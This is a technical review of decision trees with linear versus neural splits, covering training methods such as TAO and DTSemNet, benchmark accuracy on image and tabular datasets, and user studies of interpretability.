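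But hardening the tree can remove much of this accuracy. *From Soft Trees to Hard Trees* examines two causes: the soft tree's loss has many local optima, and a lower soft loss does not always mean a lower hard loss. For example, suppose one tree assigns shares of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.45 to the correct branch for three examples, and another assigns 0.55 for all three. The average logarithmic loss is 0.30 for the first tree and 0.60 for the second, so minimizing this loss would select the first. After hardening, however, the first tree misroutes one example and the second misroutes none. Simple remedies from the literature did not fully recover the lost accuracy.

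Panda, Genest and Easwaran (2026), in *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees*, measured how much accuracy adaptive neural trees lost through hardening on eight datasets. Hardening made no difference on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, where the trees had only about two decision nodes. On SensIT, which has 100 features, average accuracy fell from 84.2% to 76.4%. The standard deviation between training runs rose from 0.3 to 10.3 points, which suggests that hardening made some trees much less accurate and barely affected others.

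A straight-through estimator removes the need for hardening. The tree sends each input down only one branch at each split when it computes the output, but training computes the gradient from the slope of a smooth substitute for the hard split. Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues train hard axis-aligned trees this way. Because this is not the gradient of the function the tree computes, following it can increase the tree's error.

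### Tree Alternating Optimization

*Alternating Optimization of Decision Trees, with Application to Learning Sparse Oblique Trees* (Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali, 2018) introduced Tree Alternating Optimization (TAO), which trains hard trees without a gradient for the whole tree. TAO starts from a complete tree, which can come from a greedy method or have random weights, and improves one layer of nodes at a time while keeping the rest fixed.

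TAO relies on a separability condition. In a hard tree, each example follows one path, so two nodes at the same depth never receive the same example. If the nodes also share no parameters, the tree's total error is a sum with a separate term for each node at that depth, plus a constant for any examples that reach none of them. TAO can therefore improve all the nodes at that depth independently, even in parallel. It starts with the leaves, works up to the root and repeats. At a leaf with a constant output, the best choice is the most common class among its examples.

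At a decision node, everything below is fixed, so one can check what the tree would predict for an example on each branch. Suppose a node's left branch leads to a leaf that predicts "red". Its right branch leads to a second node, which predicts "blue" if x2 ≥ 3 and "red" otherwise. Six training examples reach the upper node:

| Example | True class | Prediction if sent left | Prediction if sent right | Pseudolabel |
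|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 5) | red | red | blue | left |
| (3, 3) | red | red | blue | left |
| (2, 6) | blue | red | blue | right |
| (5, 4) | blue | red | blue | right |
| (4, 1) | red | red | red | none |
| (6, 2) | blue | red | red | none |

The tree classifies (4, 1) correctly and (6, 2) incorrectly whichever branch they take, so TAO ignores both. Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali call the other four "care" points. Each gets a pseudolabel, which is the branch that leads to the correct prediction. The remaining task, which they call the reduced problem, is to separate the points labelled "left" from those labelled "right".

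Suppose the upper node currently sends an input right if x1 ≥ 2. It sends (3, 3) the wrong way, so the tree makes two errors, including the unavoidable one on (6, 2). No threshold on x1 or x2 alone separates the pseudolabels, but the linear split x1 + x2 ≥ 7 does, because the sums are both 6 for the "left" examples and 8 and 9 for the "right" ones. After the update, the tree misclassifies only (6, 2), which a later change to another node might correct.

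The error count of the reduced problem differs from that of the whole tree only by a constant. Minimizing this count exactly is still NP-hard for linear splits, so TAO fits a standard linear classifier, such as a support vector machine or logistic regression. These classifiers minimize a convex substitute for the error count, which computers can do reliably. When the tree is trained on a measure other than the error count, each pseudolabel also has a weight. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán (2025), in *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees*, define an example's weight as the difference in loss between its two branches.

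The pseudolabels give each split a target that takes account of the rest of the tree, which LMDT and the greedy trees of networks lacked. On MNIST, a greedily grown tree with 410 linear splits had an error of 1.95% on the training images and 11.03% on new ones. TAO started from that tree, reduced it to 230 linear splits and lowered the errors to 0.09% and 5.66%. Both trees use the same kind of split, so better training roughly halved the error on new images without adding any capacity.

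### Networks in the reduced problem

The reduced problem is ordinary binary classification, and its derivation doesn't assume a linear split. Zharmagambetov and Carreira-Perpiñán write it for a general decision function with two outputs, although their own trees of neural nets have networks only at the leaves. To train a neural split, one could fit a network to the pseudolabels by ordinary gradient descent. The flat error of the hard tree would not prevent this, because the network would have its own smooth classification loss. Suppose the care points (1, 1) and (5, 5) should go left and (1, 5) and (5, 1) should go right. A linear split can classify at most three of these points correctly, but a small ReLU network can classify all four.

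With neural splits, TAO can still guarantee that the whole tree's training error never rises, provided it accepts a new network only when that network makes fewer weighted errors on the pseudolabels than the old one. The check is needed because a lower smooth loss does not ensure fewer errors. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán state the same condition for linear splits. If training penalizes the size of the weights, the comparison must include that penalty too.

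This is a fairly weak guarantee. Even with linear splits, TAO can stop at a tree that no single-layer update improves, and Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali give no bound on how far that tree is from the best one. With neural splits, each update is also less reliable, because the smooth loss is no longer convex and two runs from different starting weights can reach different solutions.

A falling training error also does not imply better predictions, because nodes deep in the tree may receive few care points. With only 40 care points, a network with 241 parameters can probably fit almost any set of pseudolabels, including ones that result from noise.

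The requirement that nodes share no parameters also rules out some attractive designs, such as having all the nodes use features from one trainable network. A change to that network would affect every node at once, so the error would no longer separate. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán put a tree after a trained image network, but they cannot train the two together because the hard tree passes back a gradient of zero.

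### Exact gradients for hard linear trees

Panda and colleagues avoid the zero gradient by rewriting a hard tree as a ReLU network that always selects the same leaf as the tree. Their network, DTSemNet, computes the score si = wi·x + bi of every node i and passes it to two units, relu(si) and relu(−si). Unless si = 0, exactly one of the two is positive. Each leaf's total includes both units for every node off the leaf's path, but for a node on the path it includes only the unit for the branch that leads to the leaf.

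Take a tree whose root leads left to leaf A and right to a second node, which leads left to leaf B and right to leaf C. A positive score means "go right". If an input scores 2 at the root and −3 at the second node, it ends at B. The totals are:

- A: 0 from the root and 3 from the second node, total 3
- B: 2 from the root and 3 from the second node, total 5
- C: 2 from the root and 0 from the second node, total 2

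The leaf that the input reaches always has the largest total, because its total includes every positive unit, while any other leaf's total omits at least one. The totals change continuously with the weights, so gradient descent can train them like the class scores of an ordinary network. The trained weights then go back into the tree without a hardening step. The method is "approximation-free" in the sense that the network and the tree make identical predictions. Training still minimizes a smooth loss instead of the error count, and it can stop at a local optimum.

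The following table gives the percentage of new examples classified correctly on six of the eight datasets that Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali had used. CART grows axis-aligned trees greedily. DGT trains linear splits with a straight-through estimator.

| Dataset | Features | CART | DGT | TAO | DTSemNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein | 357 | 57.5 | 67.8 | 68.4 | 68.6 |
| SatImages | 36 | 84.2 | 86.6 | 87.4 | 87.6 |
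| Connect4 | 126 | 74.0 | 79.5 | 81.2 | 82.0 |
| MNIST | 780 | 85.6 | 94.0 | 95.1 | 96.2 |
| SensIT | 100 | 78.3 | 83.7 | 82.5 | 84.3 |
| Letter | 16 | 70.1 | 86.1 | 87.4 | 89.2 |

Averaged over all eight datasets, DTSemNet beats CART by 8.4 percentage points and TAO by 1.0. The lead over CART reflects both richer splits and better training. The lead over TAO is less certain, because Panda and colleagues had no TAO program to run and took its scores from the 2018 paper. Carreira-Perpiñán's group at UC Merced has since released one, dated July 22, 2026, so a direct comparison is now possible. DTSemNet trained on MNIST in about five minutes, compared with a reported 20 minutes for TAO.

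Trees that predict numbers are harder to train this way. Each leaf holds its own linear function, and the tree must output only the selected leaf's value, so the choice of leaf again has a gradient of zero. Panda and colleagues first mix the outputs of the four leaves with the largest totals, then gradually reduce the number of leaves to one. They then freeze the decision nodes and adjust only the leaf functions. The gradient is exact at every stage, but in the early stages it is that of a partly soft tree. The method is therefore closer to soft routing than its name suggests, although the gradual reduction avoids switching abruptly to a hard tree at the end.

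The new method works well in practice. On CTSlice, a dataset with 384 features, its typical error was 1.09, compared with 1.16 for TAO and 1.45 for a version of DTSemNet with a straight-through estimator. The straight-through version concentrated the data in a few leaves. In one run, only eight leaves received more than 180 examples each, compared with 20 under the new method. TAO was slightly better on one of the five datasets for which its results were available.

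Gradient training also suits reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from rewards instead of a fixed set of labelled examples. In a simulated moon landing with eight features and four actions, a DTSemNet tree with 32 leaves earned an average reward of 252.5. A neural network with about as many parameters earned 245, a difference well within the variation between training runs. DGT earned 183.6, and axis-aligned trees distilled from a network earned 86.7, even with more than 1,300 leaves.

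### When many features have to be combined

Even with better optimization, a training method must still discover which features belong together. *Optimizing High-Dimensional Oblique Splits* (Chi, 2025) studies this problem for linear splits that may use only a few of the available features. In the exclusive-or (XOR) problem, for example, an input belongs to the class if exactly one of x1 and x2 is above 1/2. If the inputs are spread evenly over the unit square, any threshold on x1 or x2 leaves both sides half in the class and half outside it, so a greedy axis-aligned method has no basis for preferring one split to another. The linear split x1 + x2 ≤ 1/2 separates the classes better because it cuts off a corner in which every input is outside the class.

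XOR problems can involve more than two features, and Chi's theory covers more complex functions as splits combine more features. But reaching the convergence rate that Chi proves takes a runtime at least proportional to the number of ways to choose the required number of features from those available. With 100 features, there are 4,950 pairs but about 75 million groups of five. The number of features a problem requires is usually unknown in advance, so it is hard to decide how long to search.

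Chi trains linear splits with a "progressive tree". Each round draws 100 random weight vectors, adds the resulting splits to those in the current tree and grows a new tree from the combined set. Good splits carry over into later rounds, and the user can stop at any point and still have a single tree. Chi then adds the remaining splits to the axis-aligned ones that a random forest can choose from. In simulations and on real data, these forests consistently outperformed several existing methods with linear splits.

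A neural network at a node could represent an XOR of two features in a single split, but training would still have to find which two features matter.

### A higher bar for neural splits

On MNIST, trees with linear splits had an error of 11.0% when grown greedily, 5.7% when trained with TAO, and 3.8% when trained with DTSemNet, which used a shallower tree. That is about two thirds fewer errors, with no change in what a single node can represent. Comparing a neural tree with a greedily grown linear one may therefore overstate the benefit of neural splits by including gains that better training of linear splits would also have produced. Neural splits should instead be compared with well-trained linear splits, over which their advantage is often much smaller.

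Training cannot always substitute for capacity. Representing the ten-feature cross-polytope exactly takes at least 1,024 linear splits, however the tree is trained. Panda and colleagues also consider their trees unsuitable for high-dimensional inputs such as images, where complex shapes require too many leaves.

The new methods could also improve neural splits. TAO's pseudolabels can train any classifier, and DTSemNet's proof depends only on the signs of the node scores. If a network fi(x) replaced wi·x + bi as the score at each node, the largest total would still identify the correct leaf, and gradient descent could train a hard tree of neural splits without a hardening step. A fair test would train both kinds of tree this way, with similar numbers of parameters, so that any difference in accuracy came from the splits.

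## What neural splits have gained in measured accuracy

The trees in published comparisons rarely differ only in their splits. A tree with networks at its nodes often also has more expressive leaves, learns its own features or is trained with a better method, and each of these can raise accuracy. To work out what the splits contributed, one has to check where each model places its networks.

### Handwritten digits

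MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each with 784 pixels. Zharmagambetov and Carreira-Perpiñán compare their trees of neural nets with several earlier models. They estimated the parameter counts for the two CART trees.

| Model | Where the networks sit | Parameters | Test error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CART, axis-aligned | none | 4,096 | 12.50 |
| CART, linear splits | none | 3,210,480 | 11.00 |
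| TAO, linear splits and linear leaves | none | 127,515 | 4.11 |
| Neural Decision Tree | before the tree | 1,773,130 | 2.10 |
| Adaptive neural tree | decision nodes and branches | 100,596 | 0.69 |
| TAO, linear splits and network leaves | leaves | 21,029 | 0.67 |

Replacing axis-aligned splits with linear ones improved CART's accuracy by only 1.5 points. The greedy linear tree is less accurate than a single linear classifier with no splits, which has an error of 7.81%. The TAO tree in the third row has an error of 4.11%, partly because it is better trained and partly because its leaves are linear classifiers. With constant leaves, TAO's error was 5.66% in the experiment described in the previous section.

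Xiao's 2017 Neural Decision Tree puts the whole image through a multilayer network and then splits on the output. Its 2.10% figure is therefore weak evidence about the accuracy of neural splits on pixels.

The last two rows are the most informative. The adaptive neural tree has linear leaves and puts small convolutional networks, which slide filters across the image, at its nodes and on its branches. Zharmagambetov and Carreira-Perpiñán use linear nodes on the raw pixels and put convolutional networks in the leaves. The two trees' errors differ by two test images. If the adaptive tree averages over all its paths instead of following one, its error falls to 0.64%, below the other tree's. Differences in training matter more than this gap. LeNet-5, an early image network, has an error of 0.67% in one paper's table and 0.82% in the other, where Tanno and colleagues retrained it.

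The linear nodes in the last row are also small. The layer sizes imply that each leaf network has 5,142 parameters, so the four leaves account for 20,568 of the 21,029 parameters. That leaves 461 for the three decision nodes, compared with 2,355 for three full linear splits on 784 pixels. The model still matched a tree with neural routers, even though nearly all of its capacity is in the leaves.

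Zharmagambetov and Carreira-Perpiñán started every leaf as a copy of one network trained on all the images. They do not report that network's own error on MNIST, so we can't tell how much the linear splits reduced the error.

### Photographs

They do give this baseline for CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. The leaves are ResNets, image networks whose names include their number of layers.

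| Model | Parameters (millions) | Test error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 0.27 | 8.51 |
| Tree with four ResNet-20 leaves | 1.07 | 7.81 |
| ResNet-32 | 0.46 | 7.42 |
| Tree with four ResNet-32 leaves | 1.85 | 6.98 |
| ResNet-56 | 0.85 | 6.73 |
| Adaptive neural tree | 1.30 | 6.72 |
| Tree with two ResNet-56 leaves | 1.70 | 6.51 |
| ResNet-110 | 1.70 | 6.43 |
| DenseNet | 27.2 | 3.74 |

Putting a linear tree above the network lowered the error by 0.70, 0.44 and 0.22 points for the three sizes of ResNet. The gain shrank as the leaf networks improved, although the tree with the smallest gain also had only two leaves.

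Zharmagambetov and Carreira-Perpiñán conclude that a tree of small ResNets is better than one deeper ResNet, but their figures support this for computing time, not accuracy. The tree with two ResNet-56 leaves has as many parameters as ResNet-110 and a slightly higher error, but each image passes through only one leaf, so a prediction takes about half as many operations. A single ResNet-56 is more accurate than the tree with four ResNet-20 leaves and has fewer parameters.

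Even a linear split on raw pixels can divide photographs usefully. In one of these trees, the root sent 28,238 of the 50,000 training images to one branch and the rest to the other, largely separating animals from human-made objects. Each leaf network could then specialize in fewer classes.

Neither kind of tree in the table is close to the best image classifiers. In 2020, Dosovitskiy and colleagues reported an error of about 0.5% on CIFAR-10 for a large vision transformer pretrained on a huge collection of other images. The tree results are now mostly of historical interest, though comparing them still helps to show which part of a tree produces its accuracy.

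### Taking an adaptive neural tree apart

Adaptive neural trees are useful here because Tanno and colleagues removed their components one at a time. Such a tree starts as a single leaf with a linear classifier. The training procedure visits the leaves level by level and tries two changes at each one:

- **Split:** add a router, which is a small network that divides the inputs between two new leaves.
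- **Deepen:** add a network layer to the branch that leads to the leaf, and train a new classifier on its output.

The procedure trains only the new parts and keeps the version with the lower loss on held-out data. If neither version improves on the best loss so far, the leaf stays as it is. Once no change to any leaf improves the loss, the procedure trains all the parameters together. This stage tends to push the routers' shares toward 0 or 1, which explains why following only one path raised the error by at most 0.06 points on the two image datasets.

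Tanno and colleagues then grew trees without routers, which are ordinary convolutional networks on images, and trees without the networks on the branches. The figures below come from averaging predictions over all paths. They are error percentages for the images and squared errors for SARCOS, a dataset where a model predicts the forces at a robot arm's seven joints from 21 measurements.

| Dataset | Full tree | Without routers | Without branch networks |
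|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, large modules | 0.64 | 0.74 | 3.18 |
| MNIST, small modules | 1.62 | 3.71 | 5.70 |
| CIFAR-10, large modules | 8.31 | 9.29 | 39.29 |
| SARCOS | 1.38 | 2.51 | 2.12 |

On CIFAR-10, removing the routers lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, while removing the branch networks lowered it by 31. The features a tree learns along its branches therefore matter far more on photographs than the decisions at its nodes. Better starting weights also mattered more than the routers. When Tanno and colleagues took the weights from a trained convolutional network, the error fell from 8.31% to 6.72%.

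The routers matter more when the other parts are weak. With small modules on MNIST, they more than halved the error. That tree used an average of 7,956 parameters per image, and its error was 1.68% when each image followed a single path. Tanno and colleagues also trained a single network, made by widening one of the tree's paths to a similar number of parameters, and its error was 3.55%. When compute is limited, dividing the data can thus reduce error more than widening one network. But this comparison is between a tree and a single network, so it cannot show that the routers needed to be neural.

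The tree without branch networks comes closest to isolating the effect of neural splits. It has networks only at its decision nodes, and its leaves are linear classifiers on raw pixels, like those of the all-linear TAO tree. On MNIST with the large modules, its error is 4.19% when each image follows one path, compared with 4.11% for the TAO tree. Neural splits gained nothing in this comparison, but the evidence is weak because the trees also differ in shape, size and training method, and averaging over all paths lowers the neural tree's error to 3.18%.

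Results for neural splits are more favorable on photographs. A single tree with networks only at its nodes misclassified 39.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images, whereas a random forest of 2,000 axis-aligned trees misclassified 50.2%. Neural splits on raw pixels can therefore do better than many thresholds on single pixels. Neither paper reports a tree with linear splits and linear leaves on CIFAR-10, so the benefit over linear splits remains unknown.

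Tanno and colleagues kept the leaves linear throughout, while Li and colleagues varied them in tests on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues trained a large soft tree with a small convolutional network at each router, cut off the branches that few images visited, and reused the resulting tree shape for several variants. Replacing constant leaves with linear classifiers greatly improved accuracy.

One experiment kept the constant leaves but replaced each router's small network with VGG-13, a full-sized image network. Accuracy rose only slightly, despite an enormous increase in the number of parameters. It rose much more when the original tree was given features from an intermediate layer of VGG-13, which all the nodes shared.

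When Li and colleagues used a search to determine the tree's shape, with classifiers as leaves, the search often removed all the decisions and kept a single branch. This flat model was the most accurate. Their explanation is that a flat classifier was already sufficient for the task and the branches only made training harder.

### Why image trees moved their networks out of the nodes

In *Neural Decision Forests for Semantic Image Labelling*, Rota Bulo and Kontschieder (2014) put randomized multilayer networks at the split nodes so that the trees could learn features as they grew. In *Deep Neural Decision Forests*, Kontschieder and colleagues (2015) noted that each node in that design learned its features separately and that such early attempts remained less accurate than the state of the art. Their own forest fed the trees features from one shared network. On MNIST, 80 shallow trees without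 that network had an error of 2.80%, compared with 0.70% for ten trees that split on its features.

Training a separate network at each node is inefficient because most nodes need similar features. A model has to detect edges and textures to tell a cat from a dog or a truck from a ship. If every node starts from raw pixels, each has to learn to detect these features again, and a node deep in the tree has only a fraction of the images to learn from. A shared network learns them once from all the data.

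Li and colleagues cite a Neural-Backed Decision Tree that replaces the last layer of a ResNet-18 and reaches 94.82% accuracy on CIFAR-10, almost the same as the original network's 94.97%. This shows that a tree can preserve a network's accuracy, but the accuracy comes from the features that the earlier layers compute, and the tree contributes little.

### Tables of measurements

Tabular data tests the split itself better than images do, because each feature is already meaningful. On SARCOS, removing the routers from the adaptive tree reduced accuracy more than removing the branch networks, the opposite of the result on images. Without the branch networks, the tree had 28,045 parameters, exactly the number in nine routers, each with one hidden layer of 128 units, and ten linear leaves. This version therefore comes close to isolating the effect of neural splits.

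The tree with neural splits tested by Tanno and colleagues had a squared error of 2.12 using all paths and 2.25 using one path. An ordinary decision tree had an error of 3.71 with more than ten times as many parameters. Boosted axis-aligned trees had the lowest error, 1.44, but needed nearly a million parameters. The neural splits look valuable here, although the ordinary tree also had constant leaves and greedy training, which may account for some of the difference. Tanno and colleagues did not include the right comparison, a well-trained tree with linear splits and linear leaves.

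Mao and Cao (2024), in *Can a Single Tree Outperform an Entire Forest?*, trained trees of this kind on 16 other regression datasets, each with 1,503 to 16,599 examples and at most 40 features. Their method replaces each hard split with a sigmoid during training and makes the sigmoid steeper in stages. It then retrains each subtree with the rest of the tree fixed. The finished tree has hard splits. The scores below are averages of R², the percentage of the variation in the output that a model explains on new examples.

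| Model | R² (%) | Average parameters |
|---|---|---|
| CART | 74.18 | not reported |
| Best earlier linear-split method tested | 78.01 | not reported |
| Mao and Cao, constant leaves | 81.77 | 7,579 |
| Random forest | 81.94 | 2,459,009 |
| Mao and Cao, linear leaves | 83.97 | 20,597 |

A single tree with linear splits came close to the accuracy of a forest of about 300 trees, with a tiny fraction of the parameters. Much of the difference came from training. At a depth of two, with only three splits, Mao and Cao's trees scored 70.2, while OC1's trees, which also use linear splits, scored 48.2. Richer leaves added another 2.2 points on average.

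The statistical evidence is weaker than the averages suggest. Mao and Cao call the linear-leaf tree's lead over the forest significant, but its p-value is 0.127, above their threshold of 0.1. The tree was more accurate on only eight of the 16 datasets. They also take a p-value of 0.877 as confirmation that the constant-leaf tree is as accurate as the forest, but a test that finds no difference does not establish that two models are equal, especially with only 16 datasets. When they ranked the three models on each dataset, the forest had a better average rank than the constant-leaf tree, which averaged 2.69, where 3 would mean that it always came last.

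Training at a depth of eight also took about 40 minutes per dataset on average, compared with less than a tenth of a second for CART. Increasing the depth from eight to twelve raised the training score from 91.0 to 96.1 but lowered the test score from 78.6 to 72.0. If linear splits already overfit this much on small tables, neural splits would need careful control of their size.

Marton tests whether training by gradient descent can improve trees with axis-aligned splits. GradTree, a single hard tree trained this way, was the most accurate of five methods on 13 of 22 binary classification datasets, compared with six for CART. Its training and test scores differed by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.18 for CART. CART did better overall on tasks with more than two classes and on a harder benchmark of 19 datasets. In Mao and Cao's regression tests, GradTree scored only 64.1, ten points below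 CART. Gradient training alone therefore doesn't guarantee a good tree, and its benefit varies a lot with the task.

Marton also combined many such trees in an ensemble called GRANDE, in which the weight of each tree depends on the leaf that the input reaches. On the harder benchmark, Marton compared GRANDE with XGBoost and CatBoost, two widely used boosting systems, and with NODE, a gradient-trained ensemble of soft trees. Marton groups NODE with the methods that replace axis-aligned splits with linear ones. The scores are macro F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and gives rare classes the same weight as common ones. All models used their default settings, and the last row gives the average over all 19 datasets.

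| Dataset | CART | GRANDE | XGBoost | CatBoost | NODE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhishingWebsites | 0.962 | 0.969 | 0.969 | 0.963 | 0.961 |
| numerai28.6 | 0.505 | 0.503 | 0.516 | 0.519 | 0.506 |
| adult | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.796 | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| SpeedDating | 0.628 | 0.725 | 0.686 | 0.693 | 0.703 |
| madelon | 0.721 | 0.768 | 0.811 | 0.851 | 0.650 |
| Average | 0.749 | 0.793 | 0.788 | 0.793 | 0.766 |

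After tuning, GRANDE had the best score on ten of the 19 datasets, but its average lead over CatBoost was less than 0.01. It reached the top of this benchmark using only axis-aligned splits. Marton, drawing on work by Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux, attributes this to networks favoring smooth functions, while target values in tabular data often change abruptly at particular feature values, which a threshold can capture directly.

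NODE's weak average is only limited evidence against richer splits, because much of its deficit comes from Madelon, an artificial dataset in which 480 of the 500 features are noise. Without Madelon, NODE's average after tuning is almost the same as XGBoost's. A test that weighs every feature can pick up noise from all of them, and a neural split would too unless training kept most of its input weights at zero. Marton's comparison doesn't include trees with a multilayer network at each node, or TabPFN, a newer kind of network pretrained on large numbers of artificial tables.

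### How much do simple models lose?

Neural splits may have little accuracy to gain on structured data if simple models can already match complex ones there. Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this in a 2019 article, arguing that complex classifiers such as neural networks and boosted trees often perform about as well as much simpler ones when the features are meaningful. The article urged people to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black-box ones. In one of its examples, a short list of rules based on age, sex and prior offenses predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use. Rudin added that a readable model helps people find mistakes in their data and improve the features, which can make the next model more accurate.

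The "Rashomon set" offers a reason to expect this. Leo Breiman had borrowed the name from Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event, to describe how very different models can fit the same data about equally well. For a class of models F and a small tolerance ε, the set contains

every model f in F with loss(f) ≤ (lowest loss in F) + ε

Rudin argues that this set is often large when data is limited or noisy, and that a large set of varied models is likely to include an interpretable one. Semenova, Rudin and Parr later studied what share of all the models in a class belongs to the set. They found that different learning algorithms tended to perform similarly when that share was large.

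For a choice between linear and neural splits, the argument needs several premises:

1. The features already express what matters, so the model doesn't have to construct it.
2. Noise or a shortage of data limits every model, so the extra capacity has little to find.
3. Some small tree with linear splits lies within ε of the best model.
4. A training method can find that tree.

Even a very large set of good networks might contain no small tree, so the third premise does not follow from the set's size. For example, if noise-free data were concentrated near the boundary of the ten-feature cross-polytope, a small tree of linear splits could lose a lot of accuracy. The fourth premise can fail for greedy methods, which sometimes miss even a single linear boundary.

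Marton's benchmark gives mixed support to the argument that simple trees lose little accuracy. On numerai28.6, every model scores close to 0.5, so a simple tree loses almost nothing. On PhishingWebsites, CART is within 0.01 of the best. But CART comes within 0.02 of the best of the four ensembles on only four of the 19 datasets, and it trails GRANDE by 0.044 on average. Marton chose this benchmark because simple models struggle on it, so it overstates the typical loss. CART is also a poor representative of simple models, and Mao and Cao's results suggest that well-trained linear splits could recover a good part of the gap. The argument seems right for many tables, but the loss has to be measured in each case.

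The argument is much weaker for images, sound and other raw inputs, where its first premise fails. The brightness of one pixel means almost nothing by itself, and a cat can appear anywhere in the picture. Removing the learned features from an adaptive neural tree raised its error on CIFAR-10 from 8% to 39%, far outside any reasonable tolerance. Rudin accepts that image models need learned features and proposes building interpretable parts into the network, for example by having it compare regions of a picture with typical examples from the training set.

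A model that needs learned features can still use linear splits instead of networks at the decision nodes, because it can learn the features before the tree or in the leaves. On MNIST, that design lost no accuracy. Li and colleagues object that a tree on learned features explains only the last part of the process, not how the pixels became features. Network leaves have a similar drawback because they are black boxes. The choice between these designs therefore depends more on what a person needs to understand than on accuracy.

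### The missing comparison

None of these studies changes only the split from linear to neural while keeping the tree, leaves and training method the same. Tanno and colleagues compare neural routers with no routers. Li and colleagues change only the routers, but from small networks to large ones. Mao and Cao compare linear splits with axis-aligned ones and have no neural splits. The effect of the neural split alone is therefore unknown for both images and tabular data.

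Such an experiment would also need a large test set. If two trees are about 85% accurate, detecting a difference of one percentage point takes roughly 10,000 test examples, or fewer if the trees mostly make the same mistakes. Several of Marton's datasets have fewer than 1,000 examples in total, and scores on those often vary by several points between test runs. A real one-point gain from neural splits could easily go unnoticed on these datasets, and an apparent gain could be due to chance.

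An older experiment suggests that the best kind of split may differ from node to node. In *Model Selection in Omnivariate Decision Trees*, Yildiz and Alpaydin (2005) used the data reaching each node to choose between an axis-aligned, a linear and a nonlinear split. On standard tabular datasets, trees with a small percentage of more complex splits, close to the root, generalized better than trees with the same kind of split everywhere. The nonlinear option was a quadratic function, chosen because it learns faster than a multilayer network, so this is only indirect evidence about neural splits. But the pattern is plausible for them too, because nodes near the root receive the most examples and can support more parameters.

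## What a person can read from a linear node and from a neural node

When neural splits gain little accuracy, the case against them depends on how much harder they make the tree to read. Researchers mean several things by "interpretable", and *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes three kinds of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can work through all of it in a reasonable time, and decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training method, such as whether it provably converges to a unique solution. Trees of linear splits have only a modest advantage in algorithmic transparency, because even TAO can stop at a local optimum.

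Simulatability and decomposability become testable as tasks for a person:

- work out the model's output by hand, with all the numbers in view
- predict the output, or how it will change, without the full calculation
- notice when the output is wrong
- state the rule that a node applies, so that someone else could use it on a new input

*Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) describes a survey that measured simulatability with multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, and decomposability with questions about what happens as one variable varies over an interval.

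### Working through the arithmetic

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Slack, Friedler and colleagues gave 1,000 online participants three models to work through: an axis-aligned decision tree, a logistic regression and a small ReLU network with three units per hidden layer. Logistic regression passes a weighted sum through a sigmoid, so evaluating it is much like evaluating a linear node. The network resembles a neural node.

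The data were artificial, with two to five features. For the logistic regression and the network, participants filled in a worksheet that took them through the arithmetic. They then saw a slightly different input and had to give the new output without another worksheet. Guessing would be right half the time on each task. The results below are for the 930 people who passed an addition check and said they had made a full effort.

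| Model | First output correct | Output after the change correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| ReLU network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

With a worksheet, people did almost as well on the network as on the logistic regression, and the difference was not statistically significant. They did worse on the network when they had to predict the effect of a change. Their accuracy of 54% was significantly better than guessing before a correction for 28 comparisons, but not after it. Some people needed more than 30 minutes to work through a network.

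People did poorly with the logistic regression too, and more than a third got its first output wrong. This may be partly because the sigmoid required them to calculate a power. A linear node in a hard tree should be somewhat easier, because people need only the sign of the sum.

The gap in the number of multiplications widens as nodes get larger. A linear test on ten features takes ten multiplications, while a neural test on the same features with 20 hidden units takes 220. Errors also accumulate along a path, so someone who evaluates each node correctly 95% of the time will follow a ten-node path correctly only about 60% of the time.

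### Reading the weights of a linear node

A person doesn't have to repeat the arithmetic for every input if the weights themselves are informative. Suppose a bank's tree contains this test:

0.001 × balance + 0.2 × age − 2 × late payments − 15 ≥ 0

A 30-year-old with a balance of 12,000 and two late payments scores 12 + 6 − 4 − 15 = −1 and fails. The same applicant would pass with 1,000 more in the account, five more years of age, or one fewer late payment. Under these weights, one late payment counts as much as 2,000 of balance or ten years of age. These trade-offs are the same for every applicant who reaches the node, so a reader can state the node's rule completely.

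The advice to the applicant is less certain because it is based on this node alone. If a node higher up also uses the balance, an extra 1,000 could send the applicant down a branch that never reaches this node.

Readers can also misjudge a feature's importance from its weight when features have different scales. In the example, the balance has the smallest weight but may matter most. If balances typically vary by 5,000 between customers and ages by 12 years, these differences change the score by 5 and 2.4. Recording the balance in thousands would change its weight to 1 without changing any decision. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) used a linear model of New York apartment prices that added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. In a 726-square-foot apartment with one bathroom, floor area contributes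 about twice as much to the price as the bathroom, despite its smaller weight.

Correlated features cause a more serious problem. Suppose the bank adds the average balance over the past month, which is nearly the same as the current balance for almost every customer. Replacing 0.001 × balance with 0.003 × balance − 0.002 × average balance would change few decisions, and both versions would fit the training data about equally well. The new weights describe the test correctly, but a reader could conclude from them that the bank treats a high average balance as a bad sign.

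The eight-feature version of the apartment model had a negative weight on the total number of rooms, because that number is correlated with the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. In Lipton's example, the association between flu vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

Long lists of weights are hard to use even when each weight is meaningful. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total. In the first two, participants saw a model with either two or eight features, and its weights were either visible or hidden. Every version made the same predictions for ordinary apartments. People who saw two weights guessed the model's predictions best. People who saw eight weights did worst, behind even those who saw no weights, although the researchers had not originally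 planned this last comparison.

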